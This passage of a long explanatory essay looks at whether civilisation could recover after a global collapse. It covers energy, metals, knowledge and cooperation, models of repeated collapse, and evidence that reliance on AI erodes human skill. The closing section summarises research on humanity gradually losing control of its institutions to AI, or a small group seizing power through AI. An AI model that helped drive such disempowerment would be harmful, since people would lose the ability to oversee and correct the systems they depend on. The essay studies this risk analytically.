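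A changed climate or a new plant disease would be more serious. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global disasters, told 80,000 Hours that losing the grass family, which includes wheat and maize, might prevent a recovery. Almost every early civilisation depended on grasses, though people in the Andes lived on potatoes.

### Energy

Britain industrialised with coal that lay near the surface and close to rivers or ports. People have since burned much of the most accessible coal and an even larger share of the most accessible oil. In a 2015 essay, Lewis Dartnell explored how a society might industrialise without fossil fuels. He also wrote *The Knowledge*, a book about rebuilding technology from scratch.

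Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that survivors would struggle to get oil, but that plenty of coal remains in open pits. He wrote his essay with other situations in mind, such as a collapse a century or two from now, or a group of survivors with no mine within walking distance. The North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice as much as Britain produced in 1850. But its miners use explosives and enormous machines. The mine is also more than a thousand kilometres from the sea, and even abundant coal might be too far away for most survivors to use.

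Charcoal can replace coal in making iron, and Brazil still makes some of its steel this way. After a large fall in population, forests would grow back over abandoned fields within a decade or two. They would be a good source of charcoal at first, but a growing population would eventually want the land for food. Britain had begun to run short of wood near its towns by the reign of Elizabeth I.

Survivors could also generate electricity earlier than people did the first time, because a generator is fairly simple once someone knows how it works. During the Bosnian War, people built floating generators from car parts and put them in rivers. Rodriguez describes an old-fashioned windmill that produced just over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year after researchers fitted it with a generator. The average European's total energy use is about 40,000 kilowatt-hours a year, so each windmill would supply little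 more than one person at that level. It could still do a lot for a poor village by pumping water and running lights and a radio.

Limited energy supplies would probably slow a recovery but not prevent it, at least the first time. The philosopher William MacAskill, who is also optimistic about recovery, argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that we should stop burning fossil fuels soon, partly so that survivors of a collapse would have some left. If survivors rebuilt with coal, they would add to existing warming.

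### Metals and machines

Survivors of a modern collapse would find refined steel, copper and aluminium in every abandoned city, whereas people in 1750 had to smelt nearly all their metal from ore. Survivors could melt this metal in clay furnaces fuelled with charcoal. In the 1980s, a machinist made a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap, and others have since repeated this.

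Some finished objects would save centuries of work. Inventors spent 200 to 300 years improving the precision screw, which machine tools need for accurate cutting. A survivor who found a good one could use it to make more.

These advantages would fade with time. Cars rust within decades, and some metal is lost at each recycling. Miners have already taken many of the richest ores near the surface, so a society that had used up its scrap would have a harder task than Britain did. Sulphur, which is needed to make sulphuric acid and to harden rubber, would also be hard to get because most of the easily reached volcanic deposits are gone. People could extract it from pyrite, a common mineral, if they knew how.

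### Books and practical skill

Survivors would know that vaccines, engines and radios are possible, and they would have instructions for making them. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries in the world. Roughly 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books might last for centuries in dry air, but in a humid climate they could rot within years.

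Written instructions are often not enough to reproduce a technology. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris about a Cold War case in which spies obtained plans for a missile, but their country couldn't build it. No single person knows how to run a power grid, so survivors would have to piece that knowledge together from manuals and any remaining engineers. Fewer engineers would remain if people had come to rely on AI for the work.

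A small population also tends to lose skills. Most pupils end up a little worse than the best teacher. A large group makes up for this because a few pupils surpass the teacher, but a small group may have no pupil that good, and the skill then declines with each generation. Anthropologists have used this to explain why people in Tasmania lost several technologies after rising seas cut them off from the Australian mainland.

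The most useful knowledge is often the easiest to keep. Many people know that germs cause disease, that boiling makes water safer and that sugar, salt and clean water can save someone with severe diarrhoea. Nobody in 1750 knew all of this. Survivors would probably be unable to perform brain surgery or make computer chips for a long time, but they could keep most of the knowledge that allows a population to grow.

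### Cooperation

Rodriguez expects terrible violence at first, as armed groups seize food and leave others to starve. She thinks the violence would mostly end once the survivors had enough food, because fighting would then be more dangerous than sharing. Some readers found this too hopeful, since people also fight out of revenge, ambition or fear of attack. Sociologists have found that people usually help each other after earthquakes and floods, but those people generally expect outside aid.

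Industry depends on cooperation between strangers, because a factory needs parts, fuel and food from people its workers will never meet. Britain in 1750 had courts, banks and a government that could enforce contracts. Survivors might remember and copy such institutions. But Denkenberger says a catastrophe might favour less trusting people, which might make large-scale cooperation harder to rebuild.

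Survivors might also blame technology for the collapse and refuse to rebuild it. This could delay recovery in some places, but it would prevent recovery entirely only if every group refused for thousands of years. A group that did rebuild would soon be richer and better armed than its neighbours. Japan's rulers kept out most foreign technology for two centuries, but changed course after American warships arrived in the 1850s. Japanese officials travelled abroad to study industry and brought machines home to take apart.

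### How long recovery might take

Population could recover fairly quickly. If 90% of people died, the survivors' descendants could return to the original number in about 100 years at the fastest growth rate on record, which was 2.2% a year in the 1960s. At a rate more typical of farming societies, it would take about 240 years. Technology is much harder to predict:

| Stage | How long it took in history | Estimate for after a collapse |
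|---|---|---|
| Foraging to established farming | About 2,000 years in the Near East | A matter of years in a stable climate (Rodriguez) |
| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial society | About 2,500 years | No separate estimate |
| Pre-industrial society to modern industry | About 500 years | About 100 years (one reader of Rodriguez's draft) |
| Early farming to industry | About 10,000 years | 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 if the first industrial revolution was a lucky accident (Rodriguez) |

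The historical times for the first three stages add up to about 5,000 years, although farming alone goes back about twice as far. The total is shorter because it counts only how long each change took once it was under way and leaves out the time before it began. Humans lived for roughly 200,000 years before anyone farmed. After the last ice age ended and the climate became more stable, people in several regions took up farming independently within about 5,000 years of each other. This suggests that farming would return if the climate allowed it.

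Industry began only once, in Britain, and then spread. A single case can't show whether industrialisation was bound to happen or was a lucky accident. Historians disagree about whether other societies, such as Song China, came close. The lack of a second independent case doesn't show that industry is a rare invention either, since other countries copied Britain before they had much time to industrialise on their own.

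Rodriguez therefore used two starting assumptions. If Britain's timing was fairly typical, farmers would take about 10,000 years on average to industrialise. If Britain was lucky, and only one rerun of history in ten would have industrialised so soon, the average would be about 90,000 years. She then estimated how much faster or slower each factor would make a second attempt:

| Factor | Speed compared with the first time |
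|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover objects | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Dislike of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 2.7, and multiplying the high figures gives 90. Dividing 10,000 years by these numbers gives her range of roughly 100 to 3,700 years. The result depends mostly on her estimate for institutions and values, which she calls very speculative. Without that estimate, recovery would take roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years, which is between nine times as fast and about half as fast as the first time. Her optimism about speed therefore depends more on the hope that survivors would keep ideas such as the scientific method and property rights than on books and scrap metal.

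Other estimates differ partly because people assume different starting points and endpoints. Rodriguez deliberately imagined survivors who had lost farming, while Ord finds it very hard to see how even a nuclear war could destroy civilisation that completely. Steam engines would count as recovery for some purposes, while others would require the technology of 1945. One reader expected a return to industry in about 200 years, arguing that the Athenians could have built much faster if they had known what to build. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in only 50 years, but it could buy machines from countries that already made them.

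### The chance of ever recovering

A slow recovery would still be a recovery, provided that nothing killed everyone first. Suppose that recovery takes *T* years on average, and that the chances of recovery and of extinction stay the same every year. If the yearly chance of extinction is *e*, then:

chance that recovery comes first = 1 / (1 + *eT*)

With a *T* of 30,000 years and a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of recovery is 97%. Rodriguez's headline range is 97% to 99.99%. But that low risk is estimated from how long all human species together have survived. Based on *Homo sapiens* alone, the risk could be as high as 1 in 14,000 a year, which would reduce the chance of recovery to 32%. The true risk is probably much lower than that upper limit.

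These percentages measure only the chance that survivors would avoid natural extinction for long enough to recover. They exclude other causes of extinction and the possibility that some obstacle would block recovery for good. The overall chance of recovery could therefore be much lower, even where the calculation gives 97%.

Climate change is the main reason Rodriguez became less optimistic. If warming made farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures stayed high for hundreds of thousands of years, people might be unable to rebuild industry for a very long time. Mark Lynas, who writes about climate change, told 80,000 Hours that crops could probably still grow in places such as Alaska after six degrees of warming. That would keep some people alive, but a few farming regions in the far north might not support the large, connected population that industry needs.

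David Manheim's fragile-world hypothesis, proposed in 2020, holds that technological progress may make societies so complex and interdependent that they become dangerously fragile. Rodriguez cites an experiment in which people managed an imaginary company supplying power to ten cities. Those who could move spare power between cities saved money, but in simulations they were 35 times more likely to lose all ten at once. Scattered villages after a collapse would not depend on each other in this way, but if every industrial society tends to become fragile, a rebuilt one might collapse again.

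A society could also rebuild its industry without regaining its freedom, as Czechoslovakia did after the war. Ord mentions, but does not rely on, an argument that modern values are fragile and might be different after a second industrial revolution. If that is right, a high chance of rebuilding industry would be weak evidence of how well people would live.

The optimistic case also has fewer independent sources than it may seem. Rodriguez's draft relies heavily on Dartnell and Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk. MacAskill guided her project, and both she and Dartnell contributed to his book. Their arguments may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the same view separately.

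### Repeated collapses

A civilisation that recovered could collapse again. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of recovering from each collapse, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of recovering from five collapses in a row is then 0.9 to the power of 5, or about 59%. The chance of recovering from ten in a row is about 35%.

This calculation assumes that each recovery is equally likely and doesn't depend on the others. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* begins with a model of this kind, in which civilisation moves between stages such as pre-industrial, industrial and spacefaring with the same odds every time. It then lets the odds fall as each civilisation uses up resources. If the chance of recovery were 90% after the first collapse and dropped by 10 percentage points with each later one, the chance of recovering from all five would be about 15%.

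The odds could also improve. Survivors might be more careful with dangerous technology, or leave better instructions for people facing the next collapse. A long gap between civilisations could help, because in 10,000 years forests would regrow and much of the extra carbon dioxide would leave the air.

Our uncertainty is another reason not to multiply the same figure five times. Suppose there is an 80% chance that recovery is always certain, and a 20% chance that some hidden obstacle gives each recovery only a 50% chance of success. The chance of recovering from the first collapse is then 90%. But the chance of recovering from all five is about 81%, because a society that recovers once is probably in a world without the obstacle.

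The number of collapses depends on how soon a civilisation can make itself safe. If each industrial civilisation had an even chance of reaching lasting safety before it collapsed, and each collapse had a 90% chance of recovery, humanity would eventually reach safety about 91% of the time. Just after a collapse, that chance would be 82%. So even a collapse with good prospects of recovery would lower the chance of reaching safety by about nine percentage points. This simple calculation leaves out the chance that an industrial civilisation destroys humanity outright.

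These models also suggest what to protect. If the main danger is that people run out of resources after a few attempts to rebuild, leaving coal and phosphorus in the ground may help more than speeding up the first recovery. A nuclear war would then be worse than a pandemic that killed the same number of people, because it would also destroy buildings, machines and metals that several later societies could have used. If resources matter less than Rodriguez's critics fear, seed stores and simple printed manuals would be a better use of money.

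## Loss of knowledge and skill through reliance on AI

People rebuilding after a disaster could use only the knowledge and skills that had survived it. If AI had already done most of a society's skilled work for thirty years, people might have had much less of both even before the disaster.

### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use a mathematical model to show how this might happen. They distinguish two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everyone in a field, such as how a disease develops and which treatments work. Local knowledge, which they call context-specific, concerns a single case, such as one patient's symptoms. The two are complements, meaning each is more useful to someone who has the other. In the main version of the model, local knowledge is useless on its own, since a doctor who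 has noted a patient's symptoms can't treat a disease that nobody understands.

People often produce both kinds of knowledge with the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own software and may also post the solution online. Nearly all of the programmer's benefit comes from the fix, while the post mostly helps strangers. A field's general knowledge therefore depends heavily on work people do for private reasons.

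AI can remove those reasons. If it supplies the repair in seconds, the programmer sensibly skips the work, and nobody posts a solution. General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and technologies appear, so it shrinks unless people keep adding to it. As it shrinks, people make even less effort, because someone who understands little about a field gains little by studying one case closely.

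Whether this ends in collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to its rewards, which Acemoglu and colleagues express as an elasticity. With an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward for extra effort leads people to cut their effort by about 34%. The value of 4 is also the dividing line in the model:

- Below 4, general knowledge always settles at some positive level. More accurate AI lowers that level but creates no trap.
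- Above 4, there can be a tipping threshold. Knowledge that starts above the threshold settles at a high level, and knowledge that starts below it dwindles to nothing. More accurate AI raises the threshold, and beyond a certain accuracy the high level disappears, so knowledge dwindles wherever it starts.

An elasticity above 4 would be very high for paid work, where most estimates of how hours respond to wages are below 1. People may find it easier to stop studying than to stop working, but this comparison makes the gentler case look more likely for most professions.

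### A worked example of the threshold

A much simpler version, with invented numbers, shows how a threshold works. Let the stock of general knowledge in some field run from 0 to 1. Each year 5% of it goes out of date, and people's effort replaces some or all of the loss:

next year's stock = 0.95 × this year's stock + 0.05 × effort

Effort is 1 when the stock is at least 0.5. Below that, people get so little out of studying that effort drops to 0.2. The stock stops changing once it equals effort, so it has two steady states, 1 and 0.2.

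Suppose that a shock, such as a wave of early retirements, suddenly reduces the stock:

| Years after the shock | Stock after a fall to 0.55 | Stock after a fall to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.22 |

A small difference in the size of the shock determines whether the field recovers. A rescue also takes less time if it starts early. If a government restored effort to 1 as soon as the stock fell to 0.45, for instance by paying people to train, it could stop after two years, because the stock would have passed 0.5 and people would have their own reasons to continue. If it waited until the stock had reached 0.2, it would have to maintain that effort for ten years.

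AI could also push the field past the threshold without any shock. Suppose good AI advice reduces effort from 1 to 0.4 while the stock is still above 0.5. The stock then drifts down from 1, crosses 0.5 in the 35th year and continues towards 0.2. Just before the crossing, it is falling by only about 0.005 a year, compared with 0.03 at the start, so anyone watching the trend might conclude that the worst was over.

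In the original model effort falls smoothly and the lower steady state is zero, but the trap works in a similar way.

### What the model claims and what critics dispute

Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis "purely theoretical". They prove that collapse follows from certain assumptions, but they don't estimate how likely it is or how long it would take, or identify any profession where those assumptions hold. In the model, people often gain from moderately accurate AI advice, and greater accuracy does harm only past a certain point. Better sharing of human knowledge always helps in the model.

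Under the proposed remedy for a field in danger, a regulator would withhold AI recommendations until people have rebuilt the stock of knowledge, then allow them permanently but limit their accuracy.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that the risk is credible but think the model is too pessimistic. Their most important objection is that nobody has measured its key elasticity, which is how much less effort people put into learning as AI improves. It probably varies a great deal between fields. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have to qualify, and they can lose their licences or be sued, so they won't stop learning just because AI gives good answers. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams or firms that adopt AI at different times, and tracking how much each contributes to shared knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that compulsory training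 makes effort less elastic, so on either account unlicensed work is more exposed than medicine.

Kallel and El Louadi also object to the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. They point to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures biologists can use. This is a fair criticism of the main version of the model, but the original paper includes an extension in which AI does produce general knowledge. In that extension, general knowledge never falls to zero, though more accurate AI advice still reduces it. The extension assumes that AI's contribution stays fixed as its advice improves. If the contribution grew too, as seems likely, total general knowledge could rise.

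Another objection is that people have raised similar alarms before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later generations worried about printing and the internet. Kallel and El Louadi think this history should lower our confidence in any new prediction of mental decline, though they concede that AI differs from earlier tools because it can do the reasoning itself. The history is less reassuring about recovery than about ordinary life, because few societies that adopted writing later had to manage without it, and books, unlike AI, don't need electricity.

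One of their proposed tests seems mistaken. They say the model predicts that AI's advice will eventually get worse as human knowledge declines, and that it would count against the model if this didn't happen. But in the formal model the advice stays accurate throughout, and it becomes useless only because people no longer understand enough to benefit from it.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins also criticises the model for leaving out older people who could teach the young. Each generation in the model is a separate group of identical people who make one choice about effort. Robbins argues that including older people would change the model's central results about stability.

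The model's weakest assumption may be that local advice is worthless without general knowledge. A patient who knows no medicine can still get better by taking the pill an AI recommends. If AI can supply both kinds of knowledge, people might live very well while understanding almost nothing about the systems they depend on. Most of the harm in the model would then disappear, but only for as long as the AI kept working. The danger to recovery therefore remains even if the model is wrong about collapse.

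### Do experienced doctors lose their skill?

The finding reported by Bengio and colleagues that clinicians became worse at detecting tumours comes from a Polish study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at four clinics that introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The clinics used the system on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

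The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth, and the fall persisted when the team adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

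However, Poland had suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme around the same time, in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to examine almost twice as many patients from their waiting lists. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided a few months earlier. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, although the difference in detection rates was not statistically significant after adjustment. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), advised caution about blaming AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of such a loss of skill.

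A larger Norwegian trial found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
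| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. The result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a loss of up to about 5 percentage points, so it doesn't flatly contradict the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues also suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish doctors may have become less watchful because they were used to having help, and that effect could fade once the help was gone.

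If this is right, a skilled doctor who loses access to AI might recover their skill fairly quickly. But all of these doctors had learned to do colonoscopies without AI, so the studies can't show what happens to people who never learn to do the task without it.

### Learning and writing with AI

Most of the evidence on learners comes from short experiments. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews many of them, with mixed results:

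| Who took part | How they used AI | How they later did without it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 secondary-school maths students | Practised with a chatbot | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Another group in the same trial | Practised with a version that gave hints and withheld solutions | No detectable difference |
| 52 software developers | Learned an unfamiliar set of programming tools | Scores 17% lower |
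| 120 undergraduates | Studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot | 11 percentage points lower in a surprise test 45 days later |
| 211 people | Had an assistant while learning | Scores 0.27 standard deviations higher, with most of the gain left after a week |
| 968 people | Practised empathic conversation while AI gave feedback | 0.98 standard deviations better on most measures |

The last two gains would put an average person ahead of about 61% and 84% of the comparison group, respectively. AI can therefore teach, but people tended to lose when it did the task for them and to gain when it explained something or commented on their own attempt.

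Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar pattern in a session of about 15 minutes. They gave people a series of fraction problems, let some of them use a chatbot, and then took it away without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the others, but the way the researchers excluded weak participants may have exaggerated this gap. In a better-controlled repeat with 585 people, the gap was much smaller, with AI users solving 71% and the others 77%. People who had mostly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so asking for answers may not have caused the lower scores.

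Newer studies had similar results. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment with 55 students, in which those with AI finished one task in about half the time. Two days later, 41% of them couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of those who had worked alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who hadn't asked solved 3.86. People again chose whether to ask, so the AI help may not have caused the difference.

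Writing seems to be similar. Fan describes a trial with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned. A better-known study at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays over four months. According to *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous review paper, those who used ChatGPT had weaker connectivity between brain regions and couldn't accurately recall what they had written. Kallel and El Louadi warn that neuroscientists dispute whether weaker connectivity means weaker thinking. Using a calculator also makes the brain work less, and this alone does no harm.

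Evidence over longer periods is much scarcer. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After the students adopted AI, their homework marks rose, but their marks in closed-book exams fell, and they also did worse in entrance exams. Researchers didn't assign AI use at random, so other differences between the students could explain part of these results. The paper also cites a study that found no later loss of skill.

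Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across whole populations. Companies record millions of conversations but don't test whether their users can work without AI, and the experiments that do test this are small. This gap matters for recovery because societies adapted to earlier technologies through education. When machines replaced one kind of work, the next generation learned another. If AI weakened learning, societies would find it harder to recover in this way.

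### Stack Overflow and redirected effort

The best evidence on shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi report that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, relative to similar sites and to places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Activity has continued to decline since. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less on subjects that ChatGPT handles well.

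People may still be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company documents, in which case the total amount of knowledge might not have fallen. The move away from public websites could still hinder recovery. Anyone can copy and print a public website, but survivors of a disaster would have little chance of reading private conversations on a company's servers.

People may also put the time they save to good use. Professionals in a writing experiment worked faster with AI, as did the customer-support agents whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, but neither study shows what people did with the saved time. A clearer example is Go, a board game in which AI now beats the best humans. After AI programs revealed new strategies, human players became more inventive and explored long-neglected moves. But Go players compete without AI and enjoy the game, so they have strong reasons to keep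 learning. An accountant may have no such reason to understand a tax calculation that a machine always gets right.

### If AI services stopped

If AI systems failed suddenly and for a long time, the most dangerous skills to have lost would be those that people need within days but that take years to learn. People could not wait for someone to learn how to restart a power grid, keep drinking water safe, distribute food without the usual software or decide which patients to treat first, whereas they could wait months for someone to relearn how to draft a contract.

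A good fallback needs equipment that people can operate by hand, instructions they can read without a computer, and staff who have practised. Ukraine had enough of all three in December 2015, when hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within hours. A fully automated network might have no manual switches, or no staff who knew the order in which to close them.

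Practice is probably the easiest part to neglect. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots had a working aircraft but mishandled it, and all 228 people on board died. *Cognitive Debt* treats the crash as an example of skill lost through reliance on automation. Investigators found other causes too, including confusing instruments, but an airline can't count on pilots to take over from the autopilot if they rarely fly by hand.

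Reliance on AI can also leave too few skilled people to do the work without it. Suppose a hospital once needed thirty doctors to read its scans and now needs ten, with AI doing the rest. Even if those ten keep all their skill, they can read only a third of the scans when the AI fails. Studies of individual skill, such as the colonoscopy trials, would not detect this loss.

Many hospitals have paper procedures for computer failures, and airlines train pilots for emergencies in simulators, but it is much harder to know how many organisations could work for a month without AI. Spare staff and regular drills cost money every year, and a firm that drops them can undercut its competitors for a long time before anything goes wrong. Regulators could measure reliance on AI by asking power companies and hospitals to switch it off for a day, at a safe time, and recording how much work they still managed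 to do.

### Shared models and shared failures

Organisations can usually help each other when one has a problem, but this works less well if they all depend on the same AI model. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in one day and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. CrowdStrike's software wasn't a general AI model, but a widely used model could also fail for many organisations at once.

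A less obvious error could do more damage because nobody would notice when it began. Suppose two systems each miss 10% of a certain kind of tumour. If their errors are independent, a hospital that uses both will miss about 1%. But if both systems rely on the same underlying model, they may miss nearly the same tumours, and the second check adds almost nothing. Doctors who had learned without AI would make different mistakes, which is one reason to keep some of these doctors even if they are less accurate on average.

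A lack of variety among AI systems may also harm learning. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, models the replacement of many specialised AI systems, each trained on local or topic-specific data, with one global system. In the model, this change always makes people's long-run beliefs less accurate about at least one thing. This result is also theoretical, and a single system might still be better at most tasks.

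Some AI failures would be less severe than a worldwide collapse. If one supplier went bankrupt, customers could probably move to another within weeks or months. A trade embargo might cut off a single country while its neighbours still had working systems and could train its engineers. The worst case is a long failure of electricity or communications, since it would shut down every supplier at once and cause most of the emergencies that people needed help with.

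### AI as a store of knowledge

AI could also make recovery easier. Some developers publish models that anyone can download, and a small one takes up a few gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop without the internet. It could translate a manual, explain an unfamiliar term, or suggest how to repair a pump with the parts available. A library contains more reliable information, but readers have to find the right book and work out how it applies to their problem. A village with no engineer might solve more problems with both than with either alone.

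Electricity would not be the main obstacle. The windmill that Rodriguez describes produced about 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which could run more than 100 laptops day and night at 50 watts each if some power could be stored for calm days. A few solar panels would be enough for one laptop.

Making replacement chips would be much harder, because advanced chips require extremely pure materials and machines that only a few companies can build. Survivors might not manage it until long after they had restored basic industry. If a million usable computers survived and half of the remaining ones failed every five years, about 1,000 would be left after 50 years and only one after a century. Rodriguez's most hopeful estimate for regaining industry after a complete loss of farming was also about 100 years. Careful storage and spare parts would slow the decline, although drives can lose their data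 after years without power.

Stored models would therefore be most useful in the first few decades. Survivors could use them to train teachers, and copy the most important instructions onto paper while the machines still ran. Survivors would have a stronger reason to learn than the people in the knowledge-collapse model, because they would know that the AI would eventually stop working.

A small model can also give a confident but wrong answer about the dose of a medicine, and a community without a doctor might discover the mistake only when somebody was poisoned. Farmers could test soil advice on one corner of a field. It would be sensible to store reference books with the models, so that people could check answers where a mistake would be dangerous.

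### Relearning from books and from practitioners

How easily a society could regain a skill depends largely on how much of it people can write down:

| Skill | What remains if no practitioner does | Likely way back |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, basic hygiene, simple programming | Nearly complete instructions | Study, over months or a few years |
| Reading medical scans | Textbooks, and old scans with confirmed diagnoses | Years of practice, using the known diagnoses to correct mistakes |
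| Surgery or colonoscopy | Descriptions and films | Long practice, with greater danger to the first patients |
| Running one particular old factory or power station | Manuals, which may leave out important details | Slow and expensive experiments |

Skills near the top of the table are hard to lose permanently while books survive. Reading medical scans is somewhere in the middle. Losing the last specialist would be a serious setback, but trainees could still practise on old scans and check their readings against what surgeons later found. A determined health service could probably rebuild the skill within a generation.

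Skills near the bottom include much tacit knowledge, which practitioners have but can't explain. The United States lost some of this knowledge when it stopped making Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads. When it needed more in the 2000s, few records remained and almost all the experienced staff had gone. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process as well as they could, but the product was wrong. They eventually discovered that the original had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. Nobody had known the impurity was important, and the modern process removed it. The work took years and cost tens of millions of dollars.

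The Fogbank engineers did succeed, so tacit knowledge may be recoverable even without the people who held it. But they had a rich government's backing, modern laboratories and samples of the original material. A society recovering from a collapse might have none of these, and might need to rediscover hundreds of such skills at once.

Learning a skill from someone who has it is far easier than recovering it after everyone has lost it. Young workers usually pick up tacit knowledge by doing simple tasks beside experienced colleagues, and firms often automate those tasks first. Acemoglu and colleagues cite work by the economist Enrique Ide, who argues that automating entry-level work can slow long-term growth for this reason.

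After training in a skill stops, people who have the skill can still teach it for a long but limited time. Suppose a country stops training specialists to read scans without AI, and its existing specialists are spread evenly between the ages of 30 and 65, when they retire. After thirty years, a seventh of them would still be working and able to teach. After thirty-five years, all of them would have retired, though some could still help. Without them, new specialists would have to teach themselves, using the health service's archives and patients willing to be examined by people who were still learning.

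## Lasting loss of human control and concentration of power

Most recoveries need people who can make a decision and get others to act on it. For example, a country that has lost its last medical specialists can train new ones if its government decides to pay for the training and its hospitals comply. If people can no longer make such decisions or get them carried out, other losses can become permanent, even while everyone is alive and the economy is growing.

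People could lose control of their government gradually, through many sensible decisions to rely on AI, or a small group could use AI to seize control. Those who lost control might still be well fed, so they might not recognise the problem and try to fix it as hungry people would. Even if they tried, they would need the powers they had lost to regain control.

### Why institutions serve people

The best-known account of the slow route is *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). They start by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Another is that the institutions can't work without people, which Kulveit and colleagues think is less visible but matters more.

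Businesses depend on people as both workers and customers, without anyone having to plan it. A café can sell coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and the share of output paid to workers has stayed around 60% for over a century.

Governments need taxes, soldiers, officials and a public that mostly obeys the law without force, so even a dictator has some reason to keep people healthy and educated. In South Korea and Taiwan, authoritarian governments invested in schools and the rule of law, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped bring democracy about two generations later. Culture depends on people too, because ideas have had to spread from one person to another. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to lose them, which loosely limits the harm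 it can do.

AI could remove these needs in the following steps:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at nearly all work, including management, policing and drafting laws.
2. Companies and governments adopt it, because those that don't fall behind.
3. Institutions then need little labour, tax, military service or consent from ordinary people, so they have less reason to serve them.
4. Deliberate control weakens as well. A strike achieves little when machines can do the work, and voters can't judge laws that only AI understands.
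5. Losses in the economy, culture and the state make each other worse.
6. People can no longer command resources or change important decisions, and have no way to regain that power.

Humans could lose control even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Some of the pressure to rely on AI comes from expectations. If students and employers expect AI to take over a profession, they stop investing in human training, and the profession then needs AI sooner.

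Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they stay well off while their share of influence shrinks. In an invented example, companies outside real human control start with 1% of the world's wealth and grow by 10% a year, while the wealth that people control grows by 3%. After 70 years, the companies would hold half of all wealth. People would have nearly eight times as much as at the start, so they would see no sign of a problem in their own finances.

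Rising pay wouldn't be reassuring either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified economic model in which wages grow during the early stages of automation, then collapse before machines can do every task.

### How losses in one area spread to others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence institutions have over one another can harm people as easily as it can help them. A healthy institution can protect people from a failing one, as when governments regulate companies, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence both public opinion and the law.

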